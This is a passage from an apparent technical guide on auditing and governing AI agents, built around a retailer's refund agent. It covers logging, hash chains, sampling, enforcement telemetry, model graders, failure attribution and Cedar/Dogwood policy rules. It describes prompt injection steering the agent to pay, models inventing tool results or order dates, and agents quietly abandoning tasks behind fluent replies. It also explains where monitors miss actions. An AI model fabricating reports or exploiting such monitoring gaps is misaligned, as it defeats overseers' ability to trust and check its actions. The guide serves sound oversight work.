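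Recording in the operating system catches some of those bypasses. It relies on eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to capture model traffic that is otherwise encrypted on the network, along with the agent's requests to the operating system. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool on 30 October, which works on Linux programs without changes to their source code. For the refund, a basic record of this kind would show that the agent's process connected to the payment service at 7.43 seconds, but it might not show which order the payment was for.

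The best choice for an audit depends mostly on who writes the record. A log can't reveal an action that it omits, so Zhao holds that an auditor has to test a claim of complete logging against a record that the agent does not write. For the retailer's refunds, the payment provider's list of payments already serves as that record. A payment with no matching span was made without being logged, and a span with no matching payment describes a refund that never happened.

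The comparison has to run routinely because missing telemetry is easy to overlook. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) observes that a dashboard looks the same when nothing happened and when the system stopped reporting.

### Why the model's own account is weaker evidence

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a harness can store that text. The text may not explain why the agent paid, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output. An auditor can check the payment against the bank's record but has nothing to check the reasoning against. If a prompt injection steered the agent, the reasoning may repeat the attacker's story. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry's spans do not expose a model's private reasoning.

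Models can also describe the result of a tool they never called, which Kodathala lists among the failures a gateway does not address. A complete trace makes this easy to detect. If the model writes that the carrier has confirmed the loss, but the trace contains no span for a call to the carrier, the model made up the confirmation. The model's reasoning can still help an engineer find the message that misled the agent.

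An approval in the agent's own log deserves similar caution. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email. The agent's log records that a user confirmed, in the chat window, an email to a press address. The firm's policy also requires a permission for that email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching one. The email therefore disproves the firm's statement, even though the user confirmed it.

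### What sampling does to an audit

Agents produce a lot of telemetry. *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes a coding agent's output as a wall of text that is expensive to store and hard to understand. One remedy is to keep a random sample of traces and delete the rest.

Suppose the retailer keeps 1% of its traces, and five of them show the agent paying fraudulent claims. The chance of losing any one of the five is 0.99, so the chance of losing them all is

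0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

An auditor would have a 95% chance of finding no sign of the fraud. The retailer would have to keep about 45% of all traces to have a 95% chance of keeping at least one of the five, and about 99% to have the same chance of keeping all five.

That 1% sample works well for estimating averages. If the agent handles a million refunds, the sample contains 10,000 traces, enough to measure an error rate of 5% to within about half a percentage point. But the sample can't establish that every refund followed the policy. One bad refund in it would disprove that claim, but an auditor who finds none still can't call the claim supported, because Zhao requires evidence that the records cover every action.

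The retailer might prefer to keep every trace with a refund over $200, but sampling software often decides what to keep as soon as a span starts. OpenTelemetry specifies which fields should be available at that point, and for a tool call the only one is the name of the operation. The sampler can detect that the agent is calling a tool, but not that the refund is for $4,300. It could decide after the trace is finished, but it would have to store every trace until then.

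An operator can save storage by keeping a sample of the detailed traces and a separate short entry for every payment, with the time, agent, order, amount and policy decision. At 300 bytes an entry, a million refunds take up 300 megabytes.

### Making changes to a log visible

A complete log is of little use if the person who caused a problem can quietly edit it. Chained hashes make edits visible. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length, and changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint. In a chained log, each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function and + for joining two pieces of text:

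h₁ = H(entry 1)  
h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2)  
h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3)

Suppose entry 2 records a refund of $4,300 and an employee changes it to $430. Anyone who recalculates h₂ will get a different value from the stored one. If the employee also replaces h₂, h₃ will no longer match, and so on to the end of the log.

An employee who controls the entire log can recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards and produce a valid chain. Kodathala, whose gateway keeps a log of this kind, says that such a rewrite is detectable only if someone has recorded the latest hash outside the system. If the retailer sent that hash to its auditor every night, the employee could alter only entries written since the last delivery without detection. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise says that even when a log only accepts additions, investigators still have to trust the company under investigation if that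 company runs the log.

Hash chaining can't reveal an action that was never logged. If the harness never logged the $4,300 refund, every hash in the log would still be correct. Even when a vendor advertises a tamper-evident log, an auditor therefore still needs to compare it with the payment provider's list to check that it is complete.

### Full prompts and personal data

The customer's message is often the best evidence of why the agent paid, but it is also the part of the record most likely to contain a home address or a bank account number. OpenTelemetry therefore leaves messages out by default. A company can instead put them directly in the spans, which suits testing, or store them elsewhere and put only a link in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the second option for live systems with sensitive data, because an engineer investigating a slow response can then read the trace without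 reading the customer's message.

A trace can leak secrets even when it leaves out the messages. *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank that started a program with a password in its launch command. The recording software copied the whole command into every span and sent it to the bank's monitoring vendor, though nobody had chosen to log the password. Outsiders can't check the story because Kröhling's company, which sells a tool for finding such leaks, has anonymised it, but it is easy to see how the leak would happen.

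Redaction software can remove much of this before the data leaves the company. It works well on text with a fixed pattern, such as card numbers, but less well on a sentence like "I was in hospital when the parcel came", which reveals something private without following a pattern. Heavy redaction also destroys evidence. If the software deletes the text of a prompt injection because it contained an email address, the trace no longer shows why the agent paid.

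Limiting how long records are kept reduces the amount of data that a thief could steal. The retailer might keep full messages for 30 days and the short payment entries for several years, subject to the law. However, if a customer disputed a refund after two months, the retailer would no longer have the customer's messages, only the record of what the agent paid.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Kodathala therefore handles requests to erase personal data by clearing an entry's encrypted contents and leaving the entry in place. A simple way to build such a chain is to calculate it from a hash of each message instead of the message itself. But if a deleted message was short and predictable, such as a phone number, someone can hash every possible value until one matches, unless the company mixed a secret value into the original hash.

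### Telemetry that triggers enforcement

All the records described so far are for people to examine later. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) presents a system that checks each span against policies as it arrives and acts on the result.

The system adds fields to ordinary OpenTelemetry spans for the type of data involved, its sensitivity, the legal region it belongs to and the chain of agents it has passed through. The software signs each span, so that a forged one fails the check. A policy engine then compares the span with 25 policies and chooses one of five responses, numbered 0 to 4: allow, alert, flag, redirect or quarantine. A quarantined agent loses its access to tools and the network. Repeated violations raise the response according to the formula

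level = min(4, b + ⌊n/k⌋),

where b is the starting level for the violation, n is the agent's number of recent violations, k is the number needed to move up one level, and the brackets mean rounding down. With b = 1 and k = 2, an agent reaches quarantine at its sixth violation.

The chain of agents is the most useful addition to the span. Suppose an order agent sends a European customer's data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. A check on the order agent finds nothing wrong because that agent sent nothing abroad. A check on the shipping agent may also miss the problem because it doesn't show where the data came from. If the span includes the full chain, the policy engine can detect that European data has reached the United States.

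Pathak and Jain tested this on five agents that processed online orders. In each of ten runs, they planted 25 violations among 500 operations.

| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Governance-aware telemetry | 98.3% | 0.9% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| Separate checks on each agent | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Cedar, a language for access rules | 76.8% | 2.5% |
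| Dashboard without automatic enforcement | 27.1% | 0.0% |

The new system missed about four of the 250, but the comparison gave it an advantage. None of the other systems received the data about the chain of agents, and Pathak and Jain ran existing products with default settings. The results are good evidence that this data helps to catch violations that span several agents. They don't show that acting on telemetry is better than using a gateway, since a gateway with the same data might do just as well.

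Pathak and Jain also don't explain how their definition of prevention fits with the way they time enforcement. They count a violation as prevented if the system blocked it before the operation finished, but they time enforcement from the end of the span, with a median delay of 127 milliseconds. The span for a refund normally ends when the refund tool has paid, so a later response can't stop that payment. It could still stop the agent's next action, such as forwarding data it has just received.

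A further test used 12,000 traces collected over 48 hours, with no planted violations. Pathak and Jain treat its 99.7% prevention rate as the more realistic figure and put the remaining 0.3% at about 37 violations. But 37 is about 0.3% of all 12,000 traces, so they seem to have counted traces with no violation as successes. If 600 of the traces had contained a violation, failing to prevent 37 of them would mean a prevention rate of about 94%.

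The system also tries to detect missing spans, which hash chains can't detect. It learned the usual sequence of each agent's steps from 8,000 normal traces and flags unlikely sequences. It detected 92.3% of omissions, and most of those it missed involved agents retrying a step in a way that wasn't in the normal traces. An agent whose work varies a lot would probably be harder to model. Pathak and Jain acknowledge that they tested only known types of violation on one agent framework, and that they don't know how well the system would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Their measurements with 25 and 50 agents used simulated telemetry without live models.

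A gateway that holds the payment is still safer for refunds, but this kind of telemetry could give its policy engine a record of earlier steps.

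## Measuring performance and finding the cause of failures

The trace of the coffee machine refund lists what the retailer's agent did, but someone still has to judge whether the agent did it well. An engineer can do that for one refund by reading its trace, but for thousands of refunds a day, the retailer needs measures that software can calculate and a way to pick out the few traces that a person should read.

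### What companies measure

| Measure | Where the number comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The final state of the order and payment records | The records may look right when the carrier was wrong about the parcel |
| Errors | Spans that end in an error | An agent that gives up politely raises no error |
| Delay | Start and end times of spans | An average hides a few very slow requests |
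| Cost | Token counts, tool fees and staff time | Work outside the trace goes uncounted |
| Policy denials | Decisions of the policy engine | A rise can mean an attack, a faulty agent or an overly strict policy |
| Requests for human help | Cases the agent hands to staff | An agent that never asks may be guessing |

Errors are easier to count than failures, because an agent can fail without raising an error. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated airline and shop agents that often stopped before finishing the task, raised no error and ended with a fluent reply. A dashboard of error codes would miss many of these failures.

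The control plane can calculate the model cost of a request from its trace. The coffee machine refund used 5,630 input tokens and 233 output tokens, which would cost about 2 cents at illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If one refund in five also needed $5 of staff time, the average request would cost $1.02, nearly all of it for staff. A model at half the price would save one cent per request, while a better model that needed staff help with 18% of requests instead of 20% would save ten cents in staff time. The calculated model cost will be too low if the trace is incomplete, for example because the fraud-check agent's spans ended up in a separate trace.

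### Fixed checks, human review and model graders

A fixed check, such as the one for a single $430 payment, is ordinary code and gives the same result every time, but it can't be used to judge whether the agent's explanation to the customer was clear. People can judge this, but they are slow. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that marking the errors in a single trace took 30 to 40 minutes.

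Companies therefore use another model as a grader. The grader receives all or part of a trace and written criteria, and returns a score and a short explanation. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) describe such a scheme from their company, Deepchecks. Graders mark each model call from 1 to 5 for following instructions and sound reasoning, and each tool call for whether it achieved its purpose. Other graders look at the whole run for problems that can't be seen in a single span, such as repeated calls that make no progress. By default, one failed span fails the whole trace. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is crude, since a formatting error may not affect the result.

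AgentCore Evaluations, an AWS service, combines these methods. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), it can score a sample of live traces continuously or run tests on demand, for example before a team releases a new version of an agent. Its 13 built-in evaluators cover response quality, safety, task completion and tool use. Developers can also supply a reference answer, statements that should be true of a session, or the sequence of tools they expect. They can write their own fixed checks in Python or JavaScript. The retailer could specify that the agent must look up the order and ask the carrier before it pays.

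The built-in evaluators are model graders. AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* explains that the service converts OpenTelemetry traces to a single format before a model scores them. The model can't check the amount of a refund if the trace leaves out tool arguments. Customers can't modify the built-in evaluators, but AWS says it will keep improving them, so a score may change even when the agent hasn't. The retailer could detect this by periodically rescoring a fixed set of old traces.

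### Testing a grader against people

To test a grader, people label a sample of traces, the grader labels the same traces, and someone compares the two. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading. If 95% of refunds are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time and catches no bad refunds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The grader that passes everything has pₒ = 0.95 and pₑ = 0.95, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. It also helps to report two plain numbers, the share of bad refunds the grader caught and the share of good ones it wrongly failed.

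Naagarajan and Streif tested Mistral-24B, a fairly small open model, as a grader on τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer, and the final state of a database determines success. Asked whether each run had succeeded, the model called 99% of them failures. They then ranked the runs by the probability the model assigned to failure and calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run ranks above a randomly chosen successful one. The grader scored 0.433, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A stronger model might do better, but Naagarajan and Streif cite another 2026 study, on a related benchmark, in which no combination of five graders and five prompts exceeded 0.65.

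This is probably because a successful run and an abandoned one can end with the same polite message and differ only in the database. For refunds, a fixed check on the payment records avoids the problem. A detector that compared the agent model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) with those from successful runs reached 0.787. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model usually don't have.

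A model can flag the wrong parts of a long trace when it reviews the whole trace at once. Madvil and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark errors in whole traces, and only 29% of the spans it flagged on research tasks matched a span that people had marked. When the same model graded spans individually within their system, 82% matched. On longer coding traces, the figures were 7% for whole traces and 86% for individual spans.

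### How small errors add up

The refund takes only a few steps, but many jobs take dozens. If every step has to succeed, and each does so with probability p independently of the others, the probability that n steps all succeed is pⁿ. For 20 steps at 98%,

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

so about a third of the jobs fail. With 100 steps, only 13% would succeed. To complete 95% of 20-step jobs, an agent would need to get each step right 99.74% of the time.

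The steps in a real run are rarely independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that a long run typically goes wrong at a single step, and that the error then affects every later step. Mistakes therefore cluster in a few runs, and the error rate per step doesn't determine how many runs fail. For example, if an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong on average over many 20-step runs, 98% of the runs succeed when every step in the failed runs is wrong. When no run has more than one wrong step, 40% of the runs have one and only 60% succeed.

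Recovery also raises the success rate. An agent that repairs half its mistakes before they do harm has an effective error rate of 1% per step, so about 82% of its 20-step jobs succeed if the remaining mistakes are independent.

A second agent that checks the first helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and the fraud-check agent caught nine in ten wrong refunds in a test. If that rate holds, 0.2% of refunds will be wrong and get past both agents. But if both agents run on the same model and misread the same orders, the figure could be close to 2%.

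### Ten harmful actions in a million

Small error rates also cause trouble for software that looks for harmful actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5  
false alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

About one alert in 1,050 is real. Spending two minutes on each alert would take more than 330 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff would soon stop reading the alerts carefully. A detector that caught all ten harmful actions would hardly help, because the false alerts come from the 999,990 harmless ones. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000.

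Naagarajan and Streif calculated the same effect for their detector of failed runs. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alerts are real if 5% of runs fail, and only 6% are real if 1% fail. They conclude that a monitor like this should rank runs for people to review.

To use a ranking, the company sorts actions by score and checks as many from the top as its staff can manage, say 500 a day. If eight of the ten harmful actions are among them, reviewers find one in roughly every 60 they read. AUROC doesn't measure how many harmful actions land in the top 500, because it averages over the whole list and reviewers see only the top 0.05%. The company can measure this by planting harmful actions in a test. It can also rank actions by expected loss. A $4,300 refund with a 2% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of $86, so it deserves attention before a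 $30 refund with a 20% chance, which has an expected loss of $6.

Better context removes false alarms if it adds information the detector didn't have. Suppose the detector reads only the text of each request. The retailer's records show whether the order exists, whether the amount matches and whether the customer has already had a refund. If checking these records rules out 99% of the false alarms and none of the true ones, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the 9 or 10 true ones, and one person can check them all in a morning. Grouping related alerts also helps, since 300 alerts from one agent just after an update probably have a single cause.

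Naagarajan and Streif warn that a company could also use a cheap detector to find failing runs and quietly drop them, so they recommend keeping the detector's alerts in the audit trail.

### The 2025 studies of what causes failures

After confirming a failure, the retailer needs to know which agent caused it and at which step. Most later work builds on three collections of labelled traces published in 2025.

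The first, MAST, classifies failures in multi-agent systems. According to Madvil and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues used about 200 traces to define 14 types of failure in three groups. The types include repeating a step, losing the history of a conversation and checking work incorrectly. Three people independently labelled 15 traces and agreed with a kappa of 0.88, so the types are clear enough to apply consistently. The types fit the retailer and the carrier less well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on agents that share a workspace, and that some failures arise only when agents have private information and answer to different people.

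Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When dataset, which records where each failure began. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest one counts:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t makes the run succeed.

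Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs and applying this definition. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to identify the agent and the step that caused each failure. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, but its best result for the exact step was 14.2%, when it read one step at a time. On the longer logs, its best method chose a step within five of the right one 43% of the time. Taken together, however, the results for the long logs were more useful, because every method correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. That may be enough to decide which agent to repair first.

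TRAIL covers errors of all kinds, including those that didn't ruin the task. Deshpande and colleagues collected 148 OpenTelemetry traces, and experts marked the span and type of 841 errors in them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of errors on research tasks and 5% on software repairs. One difficulty was the length of the research traces, which averaged about 287,000 tokens. The longest had 7.5 million, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could read only one million at once.

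### How much better the results were in 2026

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Who&When, and Madvil and colleagues revisited TRAIL.

| Test | Best result in the original study | 2026 result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs, exact step | 25.5% | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | Zheng and colleagues |
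| Who&When, long logs, exact step | 13.8% | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) | Zheng and colleagues |
| TRAIL, research tasks, span and type | 18.3% | 61.6% | Madvil and colleagues |
| TRAIL, software repairs, span and type | 5.0% | 63.8% | Madvil and colleagues |

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is still easier than finding the step. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs. However, judging by the percentages, Zheng and colleagues seem to have used only 28 of these logs, so a single log moves the score by 3.6 points.

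The gains on TRAIL look larger, but there are reasons for caution. Deepchecks sells evaluation software, and its score, as Madvil and colleagues define it, is the share of flagged errors that match a human label, so missed errors don't lower it. The human labels are also inconsistent. In one trace, an agent repeated the same malformed tool call several times, and annotators blamed the tool's span in two steps and the model's span in later ones.

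More thorough investigation also helps. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested Sauron, a system that examines each trace over several sessions. On TRAIL's research tasks, Sauron beat the best alternative by 19 percentage points at identifying both span and type together, but it cost two to three times as much with the same model.

Finding the cause of a failure also depends on what the trace records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records of what each agent received and produced. Their best method that only read traces found the exact step that caused the failure in 30% of cases. Without the agents' inputs, this fell to 19%. A company that leaves those inputs out of its traces to protect customers' privacy will therefore find failures harder to explain.

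Many published scores come from errors that researchers planted, which are much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a method that ranks steps by their wording. It found the exact step for 91% of planted errors, but for only 27% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. A vendor that advertises 90% accuracy should therefore be able to show which kind of error it tested.

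Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed τ-bench runs and found that only 66 (11%) contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. Their dataset labels the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. On Who&When, the best rule of this kind scores only 16% on short logs and 12% on long ones, so the newer models' results there reflect skill.

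### Why the visible error is often not the cause

In an example from *AgentTrace* (2026), a planning agent decides how to calculate an average. At step 3, a coding agent types one equals sign where the language needs two. A reviewing agent approves the code at step 4, and the program crashes at step 5. When asked for the cause, a model chose step 5, where the error message appeared, but repairing the agent that ran the program would not fix the coding error made at step 3.

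People can also disagree about the cause of this failure. Zhang and colleagues define the cause as the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, which here is step 3. Chen and colleagues would choose step 4, because the reviewer's job was to catch such mistakes and the run could still have recovered until then. Fixing the cause would mean improving the coding agent under the first definition and the reviewer under the second, so a company that compares tools needs to know which definition each tool uses.

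In longer runs, the cause of a failure can come long before its symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered 18% of the way through, and the median distance to the symptom was 67% of the run. Part of that distance comes from the paper's definition of the symptom as the point where the agent gives its wrong final answer or the run ends. In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. For example, the refund agent might have read "out for delivery" in one message and still paid because a later one said "lost". An independent grader that looks for such contradictions could catch some errors before the agent pays. Claude did the labelling, so the figures may share the weaknesses of other model graders.

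Sometimes no agent is at fault for a failure. Wang and colleagues searched the text of the 58 long Who&When logs and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's format allowed only agents to be labeled as the cause, and the labeled agent usually had nothing to do with the crash.

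The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to correct that step and run the rest again. Chen and colleagues found that re-running raised their accuracy in identifying the exact step only from 30% to 33%, but a company with one important failure can test it more thoroughly. A single success proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The retailer could re-run the refund from the suspected step 20 times unchanged and 20 times with the correction, using simulated tools so that no customer receives real money. If 3 of the unchanged runs and 18 of the corrected ones succeed, the step was probably the cause. If the figures are 16 and 17, the retailer should look for another cause. It can't re-run the carrier's agent, so it can only replay that agent's recorded answer that the parcel was lost, or replace it with a different one.

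## Writing and checking policies for agents

Once the retailer knows why its agent paid a refund it should have refused, it will want a rule to prevent similar refunds. Often the rule is already written down. A customer service handbook might say, "Refunds under $500 are fine, but not more than 90 days after the order." An employee can follow that sentence, but a policy engine can't apply it until someone specifies which agents it covers, which tool call counts as a refund, and where to get the amount and order date.

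### The parts of a rule

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for rules of this kind. When an agent calls a tool, the engine receives a request with four parts:

| Part | Question | In the coffee machine refund |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who is asking? | The refund agent |
| Action | To do what? | Call the tool `issue_refund` |
| Resource | On what? | The gateway in front of the payment system |
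| Context | Under which conditions? | $430, order 58213, the order date, the current time |

As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, a Cedar rule has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that covers the principal, action and resource, and usually a condition. The handbook sentence becomes two rules, adapted here from a pair in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, with shortened names:

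```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"payments"
) when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when { context.input.order_date.offset(duration("90d"))
         < context.system.now };
```

The prohibition's condition adds 90 days to the order date and checks whether that date has passed. A bare `principal` or `resource` matches anyone or anything, so the prohibition also covers agents the retailer hasn't built yet.

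Cedar denies a request if any prohibition matches it. Otherwise, Cedar allows the request if at least one permission matches and denies it by default if none does.

| Refund | Permission matches? | Prohibition matches? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $430, 40 days after the order | Yes | No | Allow |
| $430, 120 days after the order | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| $650, 40 days after the order | No | No | Deny |

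The $650 refund breaks no prohibition. Cedar refuses it only because nothing permits it.

The separate prohibition enforces the 90-day limit whatever rules anyone adds later, regardless of their order. Since Cedar denies by default, the retailer could instead have put the limit inside the permission. But without a prohibition, any one matching permission is enough to allow a refund. If a colleague later wrote a broader rule that let the agent refund up to $1,000 to loyal customers and forgot the time limit, old orders would become refundable.

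The disadvantage is that no permission can make an exception to a prohibition. To let managers approve late refunds, the retailer has to write the exception into the prohibition with an `unless` clause. That clause lifts the prohibition but doesn't grant permission. With a manager's approval, a $430 refund at day 120 would go through, but a $650 refund would still fail because no policy permits it.

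Small mistakes are easy to make even in rules this short. AWS's teaching example sets a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its code uses `< 500`, which rejects a refund of exactly $500.

### Facts the model can make up

A bigger weakness of the 90-day rule is that the model supplies the order date, which is an argument of the tool call both in AWS's version and in the one above. If a misreading or a prompt injection leads the model to enter a date 40 days ago for an order that is 120 days old, Cedar will correctly apply the rule to the false date and allow the refund.

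The model also writes the amount, but that is less of a problem. The refund tool pays whatever amount the call contains, so a limit on that argument limits the payment. The order date has no effect on the payment. It only states when the order was placed, so a rule that checks it is reliable only if the date is correct.

Some facts don't pass through the model. In another of AWS's examples, an agent may apply a bulk discount if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items. The model supplies the quantity, but the gateway reads the customer's status from a token signed by the login service. The model can't change the status without invalidating the signature.

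An order date is unlikely to be in a login token. The simplest remedy is for the refund tool to look up the date in the retailer's own records and ignore the one from the agent. The policy engine can also compare the agent's date with the result of an earlier tool call. Cedar itself can't do this, because it considers each request in isolation, but AWS released an extension called Dogwood in August 2026 that can. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses it to let an agent transfer money only to an account that it has previously looked up. The same pattern works for the order date:

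```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"look_up_order"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order: context.input.order,
    output.order_date: context.input.order_date
  }
};
```

This blocks the refund unless the order system has returned the same date for the same order in the past hour. The retailer should write it as a prohibition, because adding a permission with this condition wouldn't stop a refund that the existing permission allows.

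If the question to the carrier's agent went through the gateway, a similar rule could require that the agent has replied "lost" for this parcel, though the reply could still be wrong.

### From plain language to Cedar

AWS's product for agent rules accepts rules in English because few compliance officers write the policy language Cedar. The product became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Rules in English must still be precise. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* rejects "Allow processing refunds under $500" as incomplete because it doesn't specify who may process them, and warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable".

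The translation works in a loop:

1. A language model turns the English into Cedar.
2. Other software builds a schema, a list of the available tools and their arguments, from the tools' own descriptions. Cedar checks the rule against it and rejects a rule about a tool that doesn't exist.
3. A program called Cedar Analysis converts the rule into a mathematical formula and searches it for logical faults.
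4. If either check finds a fault, the loop uses the finding to correct the translation.

AWS reports that this loop makes the translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figure.

Cedar Analysis uses automated reasoning, which covers every possible request instead of a sample of test cases. AWS gives examples of three kinds of fault:

| Rules | Fault |
|---|---|
| Permit refunds of up to $1,000 if the customer's status is gold and the customer's status is platinum | Impossible: no customer has both, and the author meant "or" |
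| Permit a bulk discount if the quantity is at least 100, or below 100, or the customer is platinum | Always true: every order qualifies |
| Permit refunds under $100 for gold customers; forbid refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers | Conflict: the prohibition cancels the permission completely |

The program identifies a rule as impossible if no request can satisfy its condition, and as always true if no request can fail it. The discount rule is always true because every quantity is either at least 100 or below 100.

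The same method can compare two versions of a set of rules. Writing old(r) and new(r) for "the old rules allow request r" and "the new rules allow request r", the new rules are more permissive somewhere if

new(r) and not old(r)

is true for some r. In AWS's example, a rule permits discounts on orders of 50 or more items, except for limited-edition products. An editor changes the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The longer exception looks stricter, but it excludes fewer orders, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive. This may be its most useful function in practice, since companies probably edit old rules more often than they write new ones.

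When someone adds a rule directly, the software also analyses it together with all the existing rules, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*. In strict mode, it rejects the rule if the analysis produces any findings.

### What the analysis can't prove

These checks prove properties of the rules, but not that the rules express what the company wants. Suppose the model translates "under $500" as `amount < 5000`. The rule refers to a real tool, some requests satisfy it, others don't, and it conflicts with no other rule, so it passes every check and lets the agent refund $4,300. If the payment tool counts in cents, even `amount < 500` is wrong, because it limits refunds to $4.99. The handbook itself may also be wrong, if the company meant 90 days after delivery.

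AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers the newer language, acknowledges that validation can't confirm that a rule matches what its author meant. The software returns each rule next to the sentence it came from, and the owner of the document has to compare the two.

Comparing the code with the policy in English is tedious, so test cases are a useful addition. Before seeing the code, the head of customer service could write down the right decision for a dozen refunds, including one of exactly $500 and one on day 90. The retailer can then run those cases whenever anyone changes a rule. They can't cover everything, but they test whether the code does what the company wants, which the formal analysis can't.

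Some sentences have no translation at all. The Dogwood translator splits a document into single rules and sets aside those it can't express. AWS gives four examples:

- "Always act in the customer's best financial interest" isn't about any particular action.
- An instruction to redact a social security number asks the engine to change a request, but it can only allow or deny one.
- A ban on transfers at weekends and on bank holidays needs a calendar, which the language lacks.
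- A limit on a customer's transfers across several simultaneous sessions needs records from outside the current session.

Sorting these out before translation is sensible, because a model that had to translate them might produce a valid rule that enforces something else.

A Dogwood rule can also call a content filter, for instance to reject a dispute whose description contains a social security number. The filter returns a confidence score, and the rule blocks the request if the score is 0.2 or higher, unless the rule's author sets a different threshold. The rule applies the threshold exactly, but the score is an estimate, so this kind of rule can make mistakes that a rule limiting an amount can't.

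### Harm spread over several calls

Cedar evaluates each request without considering earlier ones. This makes its rules easy to analyse, but it means Cedar can't add up separate payments. If a customer returns a $900 espresso machine and the agent pays two refunds of $450, Cedar allows both because each is under $500. For the same reason, it allows the leak of payment details described earlier, in which an agent reads a customer's record and then messages the carrier.

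Dogwood keeps a history of each session, so a rule can require an earlier event, count events, or add up an argument such as the refund amount. The retailer could forbid a refund if the total requested for that order over the past 24 hours reaches $500. A second $450 request would bring the total to $900, so the engine would block it.

Policy authors have to choose carefully what a limit adds up, because changing one word in the rule can change which actions it allows. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a limit of $5,000 and an agent that starts three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the engine denies it.

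AWS's guides seem to conflict on whether a denied request counts towards such a total. The guide to translation treats a denied refund as an attempt that uses up part of the limit, while the guide to temporal policies records a denied call as an error, separately from authorised requests. A retailer that relies on such a limit should test how it handles denied requests.

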